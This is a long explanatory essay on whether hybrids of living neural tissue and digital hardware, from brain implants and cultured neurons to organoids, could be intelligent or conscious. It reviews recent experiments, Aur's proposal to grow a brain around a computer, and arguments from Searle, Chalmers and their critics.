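# Hybrids of Living Brain Tissue and Digital Hardware: Could They Be Intelligent or Conscious?

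## What biological-digital hybrids are and what is asked about them

A biological-digital hybrid is a working system of living neural tissue and digital hardware that exchange signals. Researchers build hybrids either by implanting electrodes, chips or other computing parts in an existing brain, or by growing neural tissue from cells on or around hardware that keeps it alive, stimulates it and reads its activity. Both kinds work today, implants mostly as medical devices and grown tissue as a laboratory instrument. People disagree about whether either kind could be intelligent or conscious, as much because they have different ideas of what a mind is as because they disagree about what the experiments show.

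### An implant and a dish

*A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 42-year-old man who, after a diving accident, could not lift his hands to his face or feel anything with them. Mackenzie identifies him as Keith Thomas in *Paralyzed Man Feels Sensation Again With Brain Stimulation Device*. Surgeons placed five small grids of electrodes, called arrays, in his brain. The arrays can both record from neurons and stimulate them. Two are in the motor cortex, which controls movement, and three are in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. When Thomas tries to close his right hand, a computer detects the attempt in the motor recordings and sends current through patches on his forearm, which makes the muscles contract. Force sensors in his palm measure the grip, and the computer converts their readings into electrical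 pulses in the somatosensory cortex. Only one of the three arrays there produced a sensation, mostly at the pads of the thumb and index finger, but it let Thomas feel his sister's hand when he held it.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, worked with human neurons that had never been part of anyone's brain. They used 26 cultures, each on its own electrode array, to steer a simulated creature around a six-by-six grid in search of food. The creature has a crude sense of smell with three readings: the food is to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Software turns the reading into a rate of pulses and delivers them to one region of the array. It then counts spikes, the brief electrical discharges with which neurons signal, in three other regions. One region stands for "forward", another for "left", another for "right", and the creature makes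 the move whose region has fired most relative to its usual level. After a move that reaches the food or brings it nearer, the neurons get five regular bursts of pulses. After any other move they get pulses at random. Of the 1,296 combinations of pulse settings that the team screened, twelve gave consistently better steering than the controls. (Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, the Australian company that makes the device.)

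### How signals pass each way

The hardware stimulates the tissue by sending a pulse of current through an electrode, which can make nearby neurons fire. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with 2.5 microamperes and pulse widths of 40 or 80 microseconds. The hardware also records the voltage at an electrode, which jumps when nearby neurons fire, and software logs a spike if the jump is large enough.

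All the rest is translation, and it falls to the digital controller, the computer in a hybrid that delivers signals to the tissue and interprets its activity. Translation into pulses can be very simple. In the food-finding task it is a straight proportion:

F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the smell reading (−1, 0 or +1) and F is the number of pulses per second. If the rate can range from 4 to 40, food on the left gives 4 pulses a second, food ahead gives 22, and food on the right or behind gives 40. Translating signals out of the tissue is harder in Thomas's case, because the computer has to infer what he is trying to do. Every tenth of a second it measures the power of the signal between 100 and 5,000 hertz at each of ten electrodes, and a neural network trained on his earlier attempts classifies the result as "rest", "open" or "close". Chandrasekaran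 and colleagues prefer this measure to a count of single spikes, which implants detect less well as time passes after surgery.

The two cases differ in where the meanings of the signals come from. In the dish, programmers assign them. Four pulses a second have no inherent connection to food on the left, and if someone relabelled the three output regions, the same volley of spikes would turn the creature right instead of left. Thomas's brain already had an area for his hand before anyone put electrodes there, so a pulse there feels to him like a touch on the hand. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* shows how far this can go. Three men with tetraplegia adjusted their own stimulation, without knowing what the settings were, until it felt right for a particular virtual object. Later they could match the sensations to the objects better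 than chance without visual cues.

Both systems run in a closed loop, meaning that the tissue's activity changes the signals it receives next. A brain stimulator that sends the same pulses whatever the brain is doing is called open-loop. *Intelligent Biohybrid Neurotechnologies* (Panuccio, Semprini and colleagues, 2016) still counts such a stimulator as a biohybrid because it influences the tissue. The stricter definition, which requires signals to go both ways, is more useful for questions about minds, and *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for systems of cultured neurons.

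### How researchers grow neurons

Cultured neurons used to come from animals. Schottlender and colleagues trace the first culture of separated neurons to 1974, when researchers measured the electrical properties of 400 cells from a chick embryo. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) date electrode arrays to the same decade in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. Human neurons became easy to get only after 2006, when Takahashi and Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary body cells back into stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. The neurons in Cortical Labs' CL1 device are grown from adult donors' skin or blood, as Jacobs notes in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*.

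Preparing the neurons is laborious. Zhou and colleagues treated stem cells with chemicals that block certain growth signals, so that the cells turned into neurons of the cortex or the hippocampus (a region important for memory). They froze the young neurons and thawed them when needed. They coated each chip with proteins that help cells stick, then added about 200,000 neurons in a drop of fluid, in some cases on a layer of astrocytes, the support cells of the brain. A week later they added a drug for one day to stop any cells that were still dividing. They then kept the cultures at body temperature for about two months before testing them, replacing half of the fluid three times a week. During this time the neurons form connections and begin to fire without prompting.

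A culture needs this care for as long as it lives. The CL1's hardware provides part of it by controlling gas, temperature and waste, and the neurons can live for up to six months under ideal conditions, according to Jacobs. Implants last far longer because the host's body maintains the tissue. HealthDay's *Brain 'Microstimulation' Works Long-Term To Restore Sense Of Touch* (2026) reports that five people have used touch implants for up to a decade, although on average only 64 per cent of the electrodes still worked.

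When cultured neurons drive a robot or a simulated body, researchers call the combination an animat. The creature on the grid is one. Better-known examples are a wheeled robot at the University of Reading, and DishBrain, a culture that its makers connected to the video game Pong in 2022.

Cells on a chip lie more or less flat, whereas a neural organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue, also grown from stem cells, that resembles part of a developing brain. When the conditions are right, the stem cells multiply, specialise and arrange themselves in layers. *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration* traces this capacity back to a 1907 observation that separated sponge cells reassembled into complete sponges. Lancaster and colleagues made the first cerebral organoids in 2013 by embedding balls of stem cells in a gel and keeping them moving in a rotating vessel, as *Advances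 in organoid imaging and automated morphometric analysis* recounts. Laboratories can now grow organoids that imitate particular brain regions, such as the hippocampus or the thalamus, and join several into an assembloid. Researchers can use assembloids to study how circuits form between regions, according to the review *Human Brain Organoids*.

These hybrids have far fewer neurons than a human brain. Zhou and colleagues put about 200,000 neurons on a chip where they mixed the two types, and the organoids that researchers can rent by remote access contain at most about a million. A human brain has 86 billion, according to Schottlender and colleagues.

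### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Much of the argument about hybrids goes wrong because people confuse intelligence, understanding and consciousness. Intelligence is the ability to learn and to adapt behaviour to reach goals, whether or not the system experiences anything. Understanding means having states that mean something to the system itself, not only to an observer. Consciousness is subjective experience, which means there is something it is like to be the system.

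The food-finding task illustrates how intelligence can occur without experience. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave the task to an ordinary learning program with a hidden layer of eight artificial neurons. The program also learned it after enough attempts, so it has a very small amount of intelligence by the definition above. Hardly anyone would say that the program feels something when it reaches the food, or that food means anything to it. The number −1 means "food on the left" to the people who wrote the software. Experience can also occur with very little intelligence. Someone lying half awake with a toothache still feels pain, even though they may be learning nothing and getting nothing done.

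A culture's improvement at a game is evidence about intelligence, but concluding that the culture has experiences takes a further argument. Even intelligence requires more than an exchange of signals. Panuccio and colleagues reserve the word "intelligent" for devices that work out for themselves how to reach a goal, using the results of their own actions. They complain that engineers apply the word to almost any closed-loop device, including stimulators that deliver a fixed pulse whenever they detect a certain event in the brain.

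Their criterion is for the artificial half of a hybrid, but it also raises the question of which half is adapting, since "the hybrid learned" could be true of two systems and mean quite different things. In Thomas's system, software does much of the adapting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained the program that reads his intentions, then froze it for five months of use, and a second learning program regulates the force of his grip. In the dish experiment, Zhou and colleagues held all the software fixed during each trial, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

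### What a mind might require

Three views recur in the debate. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the material. A functionalist can accept a chip as a replacement for a piece of brain if it does the same job in the same place. On this view, a culture of living cells would have no mind if it ran the wrong computation.

Biological naturalism, the philosopher John Searle's name for his own position, is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. Searle compared simulating consciousness to simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. He accepted that machines can think, since he held that brains are machines that think.

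Enactivists hold that mind arises from a living body regulating itself while it acts in its surroundings. They therefore ask whether the whole system sustains itself and has something at stake in what it does, rather than looking for mind in the program or the neurons.

Two scientific theories of consciousness also come up often. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory equates consciousness with a physical system's capacity to affect itself as a unified whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Phi depends on how the system's parts physically act on one another, so two systems that behave identically can have different phi, and a conventional computer could simulate a brain perfectly and still have a phi close to zero. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised brain processes run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all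 of them at once, for uses such as speech, memory and planning. The theory specifies how a system must be organised but not what it must be made of, so many of its supporters think electronics could have a workspace too.

### The Chinese Room

The main critics of hybrids build on a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, by Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, sets it out at length. Searle was arguing against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a 1970s program that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man ordered a hamburger and then stormed out of the restaurant, the program would answer, when asked, that he did not eat it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese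 symbols, and he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. With practice his replies become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands none of the Chinese. He is doing everything that a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The "robot reply" is that the room lacks contact with the world, and that if the computer were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbols would be about something. Searle answers that the cameras only send more symbols into the room. He could follow the rulebook and send out the symbols that move the limbs without knowing that he was steering a robot or what its cameras were pointed at.

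The argument is about understanding. It grants that the room answers correctly, so it does not challenge intelligence in the behavioural sense. Its conclusion is about programs, so applying it to living neurons needs a separate argument. Many philosophers reject the argument outright, most often on the grounds that the man is only one component and the whole system understands. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. John Haugeland objected that someone who had memorised all those rules might resemble a patient with two personalities: Searle, who knows no Chinese, and "Hao", who reads and writes it. Searle's sincere report that he understands nothing would not settle what Hao understands.

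### The disputed questions

Haugeland's worry about two minds in one head was hypothetical when he raised it in a debate about computers. With hybrids, it becomes a practical question, alongside two others.

Can the digital part carry any of the mind? Thomas's computer reads his intentions and supplies sensations, and it seems natural to call it a tool, like a hearing aid. The answer is less clear for electronics that took over all the work of the touch cortex. Functionalists and biological naturalists would disagree about what would happen to the patient.

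The researcher Dorian Aur has proposed growing neural tissue around a digital controller that would shape its development. Part of the appeal is that living neurons remove one objection to machine consciousness, that silicon is the wrong material. But the tissue has no body of its own, and somebody else assigns the meanings of the pulses that reach it, so whether it could have a mind is still an open question.

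Another question is whose mind it would be. If an implant contributes to experience, the experience could belong to the patient or, if Haugeland's suspicion carries over, to something else in the patient's head. A culture has no patient, so if anything is felt there, the subject might be the tissue alone or the tissue and the controller together. Thomas could tell the researchers that he felt his sister's hand, but with a culture, experimenters have only spike counts translated by their own software.

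## The case for growing living tissue around a digital controller

The best reason to grow a brain around a computer is that nobody knows what makes brains conscious. Engineers trying to build a conscious machine from electronics have to choose which features of the brain to copy, and they may leave out the one that consciousness depends on. Growing neural tissue avoids this choice, because tissue that develops normally has all the features of a brain, including any that scientists haven't discovered. In *Can we build a conscious machine?*, Aur (2014) bases a research plan on this idea and says the plan "does not require a full understanding of consciousness".

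In the first phase of the plan, researchers grow a full-size human brain from stem cells while a computer keeps it alive and guides its development. The second phase begins once the brain's regions are as developed as a newborn's. The computer then connects the brain to a virtual world and trains it there. Aur predicts that the brain will become conscious at some point during the training.

Suppose the first phase produced a close copy of a newborn's brain. Computational functionalists would expect it to be capable of having a mind, since it could run the same computations as a baby's brain. Biological naturalists would expect the same because it is living brain tissue. Under integrated information theory, it would have a high phi because its parts act on one another as those of a baby's brain do. Supporters of all three theories could therefore agree about this brain, though enactivists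 would question its lack of a body. But the agreement depends on how close the copy is. If the tissue is far smaller than a brain, or has the right cells in the wrong arrangement, supporters of each theory can point to something missing.

### Growing a full-size brain

Aur modelled the first phase on the cerebral organoids that Lancaster and colleagues had made a year earlier. He proposed growing organoids and letting them assemble themselves into connected regions. He acknowledged that Lancaster's organoids did not form quite the same regions as a normal brain and that they stopped developing after two months.

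Today's organoids are better but still tiny. A team at Johns Hopkins University joined tissue from several brain regions to early blood vessels and got an organoid with 6 to 7 million neurons, as SciTechDaily's *This Tiny Brain Grown in a Lab Could Revolutionize Mental Health Research* (2025) reports. An adult brain has roughly 13,000 times as many. The organoid's neuron types resembled those of a 40-day-old fetus. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) lists wide variation between organoids among the field's main unsolved problems, along with immaturity and the lack of blood vessels.

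Organoids stay small because they lack blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surrounding fluid, and they don't reach the middle of an organoid more than about 500 to 700 micrometres across, according to the review *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms*. The organoid may keep growing, to nearly 4 millimetres in long-term cultures according to *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration*, but cells in its core die. *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids* (Qian, 2026) explains that the dying core disrupts the radial glia, the stem cells that produce the cortex's neurons and guide them outwards, so the organoid stops developing before making the cell types that normally appear late. Most organoids therefore can't model anything after the late second trimester of pregnancy.

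Aur expected blood vessels to be a problem and proposed trying a 2013 method for growing liver tissue. The reporter who covered his paper in Vice's *Are Biological Building Blocks the Secret to Machine Consciousness?* objected that he was inferring from work on livers that a brain could be grown. The liver experiment also involved a transplant into a mouse. The human vessels filled with blood once they had joined the mouse's, but tissue in a dish has no host vessels to join.

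Researchers can now grow vessels in brain organoids, but Qian explains that these carry no real flow. Many of the vessels are dead ends, nothing pumps fluid through them, and they are typically less than 5 micrometres wide. A tube's resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its radius, so halving the radius makes it sixteen times harder to push fluid through. The culture fluid also carries much less oxygen than blood does. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, has since grown vessels with hollow channels throughout a cortical organoid. The Week's *Growing a brain in the lab* reports that Lancaster called this a "major step", though still a long way from "truly functional" vessels.

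Slicing organoids keeps the inner cells alive. Qian reports that slices 500 micrometres thick went on producing neurons for at least 150 days. But the method works by keeping the tissue thin, so it doesn't help with growing a whole brain.

The most effective method is to put the organoid in an animal, whose blood vessels grow into it within weeks. In September 2026 a Stanford group under Sergiu Pașca described mice it had genetically altered to grow almost no cortex. Human organoids took hold in the empty space and formed active circuits, as The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports. After about three months they made up more than 90 per cent of the cortical tissue, and their fibres reached as far as the neck end of the spinal cord, according to IBTimes Australia's *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*.

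Even so, the tissue stayed immature. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said its activity resembled that of developing tissue rather than a mature cortex. He added that the connections did not yet prove that the graft worked as part of the mouse's brain.

### A computer in place of a body

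Human brain tissue, then, grows best when a living body keeps it supplied, a job Aur planned to give to a computer. The computer would read tiny sensors in the tissue, work out when the tissue needed oxygen, nutrients or growth factors (proteins that help neurons survive and develop), and supply them.

Parts of this exist. Qian describes chips that pump fluid through channels beneath or around an organoid, with optional sensors for oxygen, acidity and metabolic products. Organoids on these chips survive better than those in still fluid and have more mature electrical activity. Many of the chips hold only one organoid, which is a problem for researchers who need to run dozens of copies of an experiment, but it isn't a problem for Aur because he wants to grow a single brain.

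A harder problem is that the computer can supply only the developmental signals that biologists have identified. In 2022 Pașca's group transplanted organoids into rats, where they grew larger, formed better connections and were more active than organoids in dishes. Pașca thinks living animals provide important developmental cues, and says that in a dish "we simply don't know what to add", according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*. Live Science's *Scientists just discovered a big limitation in lab-grown minibrains* reports that the biologist Simon Hippenmeyer, whose group found that stem cells in mouse organoids lose the normal timing of development, hopes to find the missing signals and add them back. If he succeeds, a computer could deliver them on schedule. Aur's plan may not need a theory of consciousness, but it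 does need a more complete theory of brain development than biologists now have.

Maturing takes time as well, apparently about as long as in a child. In *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*, Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues (2025) kept organoids alive for five years in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard. Each was the size of a peppercorn and had more than a million cells, according to Harvard. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the cells aged on a human timetable and took on patterns of gene activity that normally appear after birth. But after about a year the neurons began to decline. The team grew new organoids in a fluid with less glucose and more natural ion concentrations, and at one year these had more neurons, more mature synapses (the connections between neurons) and stronger electrical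 activity.

Arlotta would like a faster method, but asks whether speeding up development would give "the same brain or a different brain". The same concern applies to Aur's proposal, because he wants to build the tissue quickly and his argument relies on it being a faithful copy.

### Wiring that grows with the tissue

Aur wanted the wiring inside the brain from the start. Carbon nanotubes would support the cells and carry signals both ways between the brain and the computer. Uneven electric fields would push cells into position, a technique called dielectrophoresis.

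Researchers can now grow tissue with electronics inside it, though mostly using other materials. *Nanoenabled Bioelectrical Modulation* describes scaffolds that combine silicon nanowires with collagen and similar substances. Neurons and heart cells formed three-dimensional tissue on them, and the nanowires measured its electrical activity and acidity. Jia Liu, a bioengineer at Harvard, and colleagues went further with "cyborg organoids". They put a soft, stretchable mesh of electronics among stem cells at an early stage, and the cells carry it inside as they fold into an organoid. *Bioinspired flexible electronics for seamless neural interfacing and chronic recording* shows such a mesh spread evenly through a human heart organoid, and *Bridging the Gap* describes a version that supports long-term recording from single cells. So far researchers have mostly used these meshes to record, as *Organoid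 Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* points out, whereas Aur's plan also requires them to stimulate.

In 2025 Liu's group did something similar in whole animals. They laid a mesh on the neural plate of frog embryos, the flat sheet of cells that folds up to form the brain. The mesh folded with the sheet, and the researchers could then record from the tadpoles' brains as they developed.

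The tadpoles are hard to classify. The electronics went in before they had brains, so this isn't implantation in the usual sense, but the result is a tadpole with electrodes in its brain. *Integrating living biomaterials into neuroelectronic systems* describes another mixed case, in which researchers put human organoids grown in a dish into the already formed cortex of mice, along with transparent graphene electrodes. About three weeks later, the electrodes over the organoid picked up responses to visual stimuli roughly as strong as those in the surrounding cortex.

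Growing along with a brain doesn't seem to be enough to make electronics part of a mind. The tadpole's mesh only records, so it seems no more a part of the tadpole's mind than an electrode that a surgeon implants later. Aur's hardware would shape and train the tissue, but an implant in an adult brain can do some of that too.

### Training in a virtual world

The training would start with the stream of sensations and movements that a baby deals with, and move on to richer and more natural scenes as the brain developed. Communication would become properly two-way once the brain could use the computer to meet its basic needs. The brain could then "move" around the virtual world and learn from what happened. Aur says researchers could mix in the real world as well, in reply to the objection that the brain would be growing up in a deprived environment.

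Aur has good reason to want some sort of training, since sensory input shapes the developing cortex in babies. But his timetable is puzzling, because most people believe that newborns can already feel pain. If the first phase produces a brain like a newborn's, it may be conscious before the training begins. If it isn't conscious by then, it probably lacks something a newborn's brain has, and it's unclear why training would supply it. Training is a way to produce intelligence, and Aur tends to assume that consciousness comes with it, as when he writes of "conscious (intelligent) machines".

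Nobody knows how to deliver rich scenes to neural tissue, either. Talavera and Ulmann (2025) conclude in *Brain Organoid Computing* that there is still no general, reliable way to get information into or out of an organoid.

Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), in *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, offer a more detailed argument for training. (Aur thanks Pereira in his paper.) They want to "educate" organoids with recordings from the Amazon rainforest. In a simplified version using only sound, one region of the organoid would get birdsong, another the rhythm of raindrops, a third insects and frogs, and a fourth the wind in the leaves. Repeated stimulation strengthens the connections it activates, so each region should come to specialise in its own kind of pattern. A program would monitor the organoid's output and reward a good mix of variety and repetition with glucose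 or dopamine.

The three argue that this would make organoids sentient, though they use the word unusually, to mean having the capacity to feel rather than feeling itself. They think this capacity depends on slow waves of calcium and other ions in networks of neurons and astrocytes. An organoid has the right cells to produce such waves but lacks the structured input that a growing animal gets from its surroundings. If researchers supply that input, the capacity should develop. They also predict that conscious experience will follow, because organoids contain the same cell types as the human nervous system.

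Calcium waves in astrocytes are real, and an organoid may well need input to form normal circuits. That the waves are the basis of feeling is a hypothesis. The prediction about experience is weaker still, since a person under general anaesthetic has all the right types of cell and feels nothing. The paper is a proposal and has no results to report, and one of its planned tests would not settle much. The organoid's spikes would drive a synthesiser that generates virtual reality, and a human committee would judge the feeling that the product conveyed. Birdsong and rain can move people without an organoid's help. (Pereira and colleagues would also look for physiological markers.)

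Both proposals put off the ethical problem. Aur suggests starting with animal cells, though he thinks animals may be conscious too. Pereira and colleagues would address it only once an organoid has feelings, when someone would already have made one that does.

### Proteins, fields and a hot wire

Aur has an unusual theory of the brain, called neuroelectrodynamics. The plan so far doesn't depend on it, but he uses it to explain why his machine would be conscious and a digital computer would not. Neuroscientists usually interpret spikes by looking at which neurons fire and when, but Aur thinks the timing shows only that a neuron is responding to something. In his theory, proteins inside neurons store meaningful information. When a neuron fires, the electric field of the spike picks up the vibrations of these proteins and carries the information wirelessly to other cells, where it changes their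 proteins. Waves from many cells interfere, which combines their information across the brain. This is why Aur insists on keeping the cells in the right positions relative to one another.

Some of these ideas are widely accepted. Lasting memories depend on changes in proteins at synapses, and the electric field around a group of active neurons can slightly affect when their neighbours fire. Spikes also differ in height, shape and duration, and Talavera and Ulmann say these differences carry information.

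That is far from showing that proteins broadcast meanings. Aur puts the important vibrations in the terahertz range, around a trillion cycles a second, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. In radio, a fast carrier wave conveys a slower signal, but Aur proposes that a slow spike conveys a signal about a billion times faster, and he doesn't explain how. Watery tissue also absorbs terahertz waves within a fraction of a millimetre.

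His evidence doesn't close the gap. He cites an experiment that linked brain recordings from one person to a magnetic stimulator on another person's head, but it showed only that equipment outside the skull can detect and trigger brain activity. He also cites a much-criticised claim by the virologist Luc Montagnier that bacterial DNA in diluted solutions emits electromagnetic waves.

Aur explains the tipping point by comparing the brain to a wire that heats up as the current through it increases, with no visible effect until it glows. He argues that training similarly adds meaningful information to the brain until consciousness appears. But a warm wire already gives off infrared light, and at around 500 degrees Celsius the light becomes visible to human eyes. If consciousness were like that, the brain would have had a little of it all along, and the threshold would only mark the point at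 which an observer could detect it.

He also uses the hot wire to argue against computer simulations, since simulating a hot wire produces no light. Searle made the same point with a simulated rainstorm, and functionalists answer both arguments in the same way. Light is a physical product, whereas a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and functionalists think minds are more like calculations. The analogy will appeal mainly to people who already agree with Aur.

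Someone asked Aur about building a conscious machine from billions of artificial spiking neurons and memristors. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through it, so it keeps a trace of its past, somewhat as a synapse does. Talavera and Ulmann mention memristor circuits that learned to steer a remote-controlled car from camera images. Aur accepts that such devices can adapt but denies that they could be conscious on their own. He says conscious machines become possible if the system includes living, developing tissue.

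This leaves open whether the chips would be part of what is conscious or only attached to it. Apart from the theory of fields, Aur also says little about what the tissue adds. Talavera and Ulmann suggest, more modestly, that organoids include what brain-like chips simplify or leave out. These chips model neurons crudely, neglect most of what dendrites (the branches that receive signals) do, and usually omit astrocytes. That is a good reason to use tissue now, but it could stop applying if chips improve.

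### What is left of the plan

When the paper appeared, Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, told Vice that it was "a wonderful opportunity to exercise scepticism". Vice didn't quote his reasons, but its reporter complained that nothing in the paper showed that anyone could build the system or that it would be conscious.

Aur forecast that an international collaboration could probably build the first machine in less than five years and for far less than a billion euros, the initial cost of the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain. He gave no budget. Twelve years later, nobody has grown a full-size human brain, and Arlotta's group needed five years to mature some organoids the size of a peppercorn. The bioethicist Lomax Boyd, who works with organoid researchers, told Undark (2026) that the technology is "not a big brain in a vat"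 but something "much more modest and basic".

The argument from copying assumes that a normal human brain with suitable input is enough for consciousness, and that researchers can grow something close enough to one. It does not depend on the forecast, which was wrong, or on the theory of proteins and fields, which has little support. Many scientists would accept the first assumption. The second is not yet true, but the obstacles, mainly blood supply and unidentified developmental signals, look like problems that biologists could solve.

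Dropping the theory makes the computer less important. If a grown brain were conscious because it closely resembled a natural one, the computer would keep it alive and train it, and the result would be a conscious brain with a machine attached. One of Aur's questioners complained that he was proposing to build a brain, not a machine. Aur replied that the outcome would be "a machine that can be truly alive", but this answers the objection only by relabeling the brain as a machine.

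The computer would play a larger role if researchers connected many small organoids electronically instead of growing one large brain. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun told The New York Times (2025) he was concerned that large arrays of organoids, built for computing, might spontaneously gain some features of the human brain. In such an array, electronics would carry signals between organoids, much as nerve fibres carry signals between regions of a brain. If the array had a single mind, the electronics would form part of its physical basis.

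## The case that implanted electronics could carry part of a mind

Like electronics linking organoids, an implant might count as part of a mind by doing a job that living tissue normally does. If a chip takes over the work of some neurons and does it exactly as they did, it is hard to say why the patient's experience should change. The philosopher David Chalmers built an argument on this idea in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) Andreas Mogensen, who criticizes the argument in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), still calls it perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system needn't be made of any particular material.

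Chalmers argues that if two systems have the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain, they have the same experiences. He calls this principle organisational invariance. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. To specify it, you list the parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The list doesn't include what the parts are made of. The grain is fine enough if the description determines how the whole system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain would probably be fine enough.

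Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, had objected to this kind of view by imagining the population of China organised to do the work of a brain. It seems absurd that the crowd would have a mind. Chalmers answers that it seems just as absurd for a hundred billion cells to have one, even though they do. He wanted an argument that didn't rest on conflicting intuitions about strange systems, so he started with an ordinary person and imagined changing one neuron at a time.

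### Replacing the neurons

Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip. The chip needs tiny converters to translate between its digital signals and the electrical and chemical signals of the living cells around it. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, without converters between them. As the patch of silicon grows, it needs converters only at its edges, where it meets living cells. Once the surgeons have replaced every neuron, no biochemistry is left.

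1. For every possible input, each chip gives the same output as the neuron it replaces.
2. The rest of the brain therefore gets the same signals as before, so you behave as before and describe your experience in the same words.
3. As the replacement goes on, your experience either continues, vanishes suddenly at some step, or fades without your noticing.
4. It is implausible that experience would vanish suddenly.
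5. It is implausible that experience would fade unnoticed.
6. So your experience probably continues, even when you have no neurons left.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take you from rich experience to none. Surgeons could then make your whole visual field blink on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers notes that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he adds that the surgeons could divide the crucial component into ten pieces and replace those in turn. Either experience would fade over the ten steps, or it would vanish when a single piece was replaced. In the second case, the surgeons could divide that piece too, and so on until all your experience depended on a tiny part of one cell.

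Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, who is at a basketball game with half his neurons replaced. Joe raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Experience does fade in ordinary cases, such as when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, whereas Joe can still tell apart shades of red that look the same to him.

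Critics attack premise 5 most. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist they can see, so it is possible to be badly wrong about your own experience. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. According to Mogensen, Block answers that Joe is impaired too, since his introspection gives him false results. Chalmers says Joe is healthy because his brain has the same functional organisation as a healthy one, but the two sides disagree about whether that is enough for a healthy mind. Mogensen thinks Block has a point, but he also thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the premise.

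### Red, blue and a switch

Even if the argument works, a silicon brain might have vivid experiences of the wrong kind, such as blue where neurons produced red. Joe's case doesn't rule this out, because if red drifted slowly towards blue, the person at each stage of the replacement would still be right that their experience was vivid and full of distinctions. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule out such a shift.

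Suppose that when you look at an apple you see red, and your all-silicon counterpart sees blue. Replacing your neurons with silicon can be divided into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must change the colour enough for a person to notice. Surgeons then build the silicon circuit for that step and install it in your head beside the neurons that do the same job. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and a switch controls which one sends its outputs to the rest of your brain.

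Suppose the apple you are staring at turns from red to blue when the surgeons flip the switch, and back to red when they flip it again. You would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would get the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that experience can't depend on which circuit is running. He limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain because swapping half of it might create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare. He also admits that the argument can't rule out differences too slight to notice.

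In 1995 Chalmers considered this much harder for an opponent to accept than Joe's case, though Mogensen notes that Chalmers has since come to regard the fading argument as the stronger of the two. Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it hard to accept. He argues that introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input from the back. Block objects more broadly that stories about replacing neurons beg the question, because if experience does depend on the material, it will change as the material is replaced. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports this objection and adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing a change. Psychologists have shown that people can miss large alterations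 to a scene in front of them, but this mostly happens when they are attending to something else, and Chalmers's subject is staring at the apple.

Schwitzgebel's objection avoids that weakness. The two circuits have identical outputs by design, so you would report an unchanging red whether or not your experience changed. Chalmers says that if anyone ran the experiment, this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But both sides predict the report, so it can't favour either. Proposals to test a chip by asking the patient face the same difficulty. Chalmers's argument is left resting on the premise that people who are awake, rational and paying attention notice large changes in their experience. That has been true so far, but only of people whose brains are made entirely of cells.

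### Searle's patient

Searle imagined a different outcome for someone whose neurons were being replaced by silicon. The patient is going blind. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she can't see anything, but she hears her own voice say, out of her control, that she sees a red object. Unlike Joe, she knows that her experience is shrinking to nothing while her outward behaviour stays the same.

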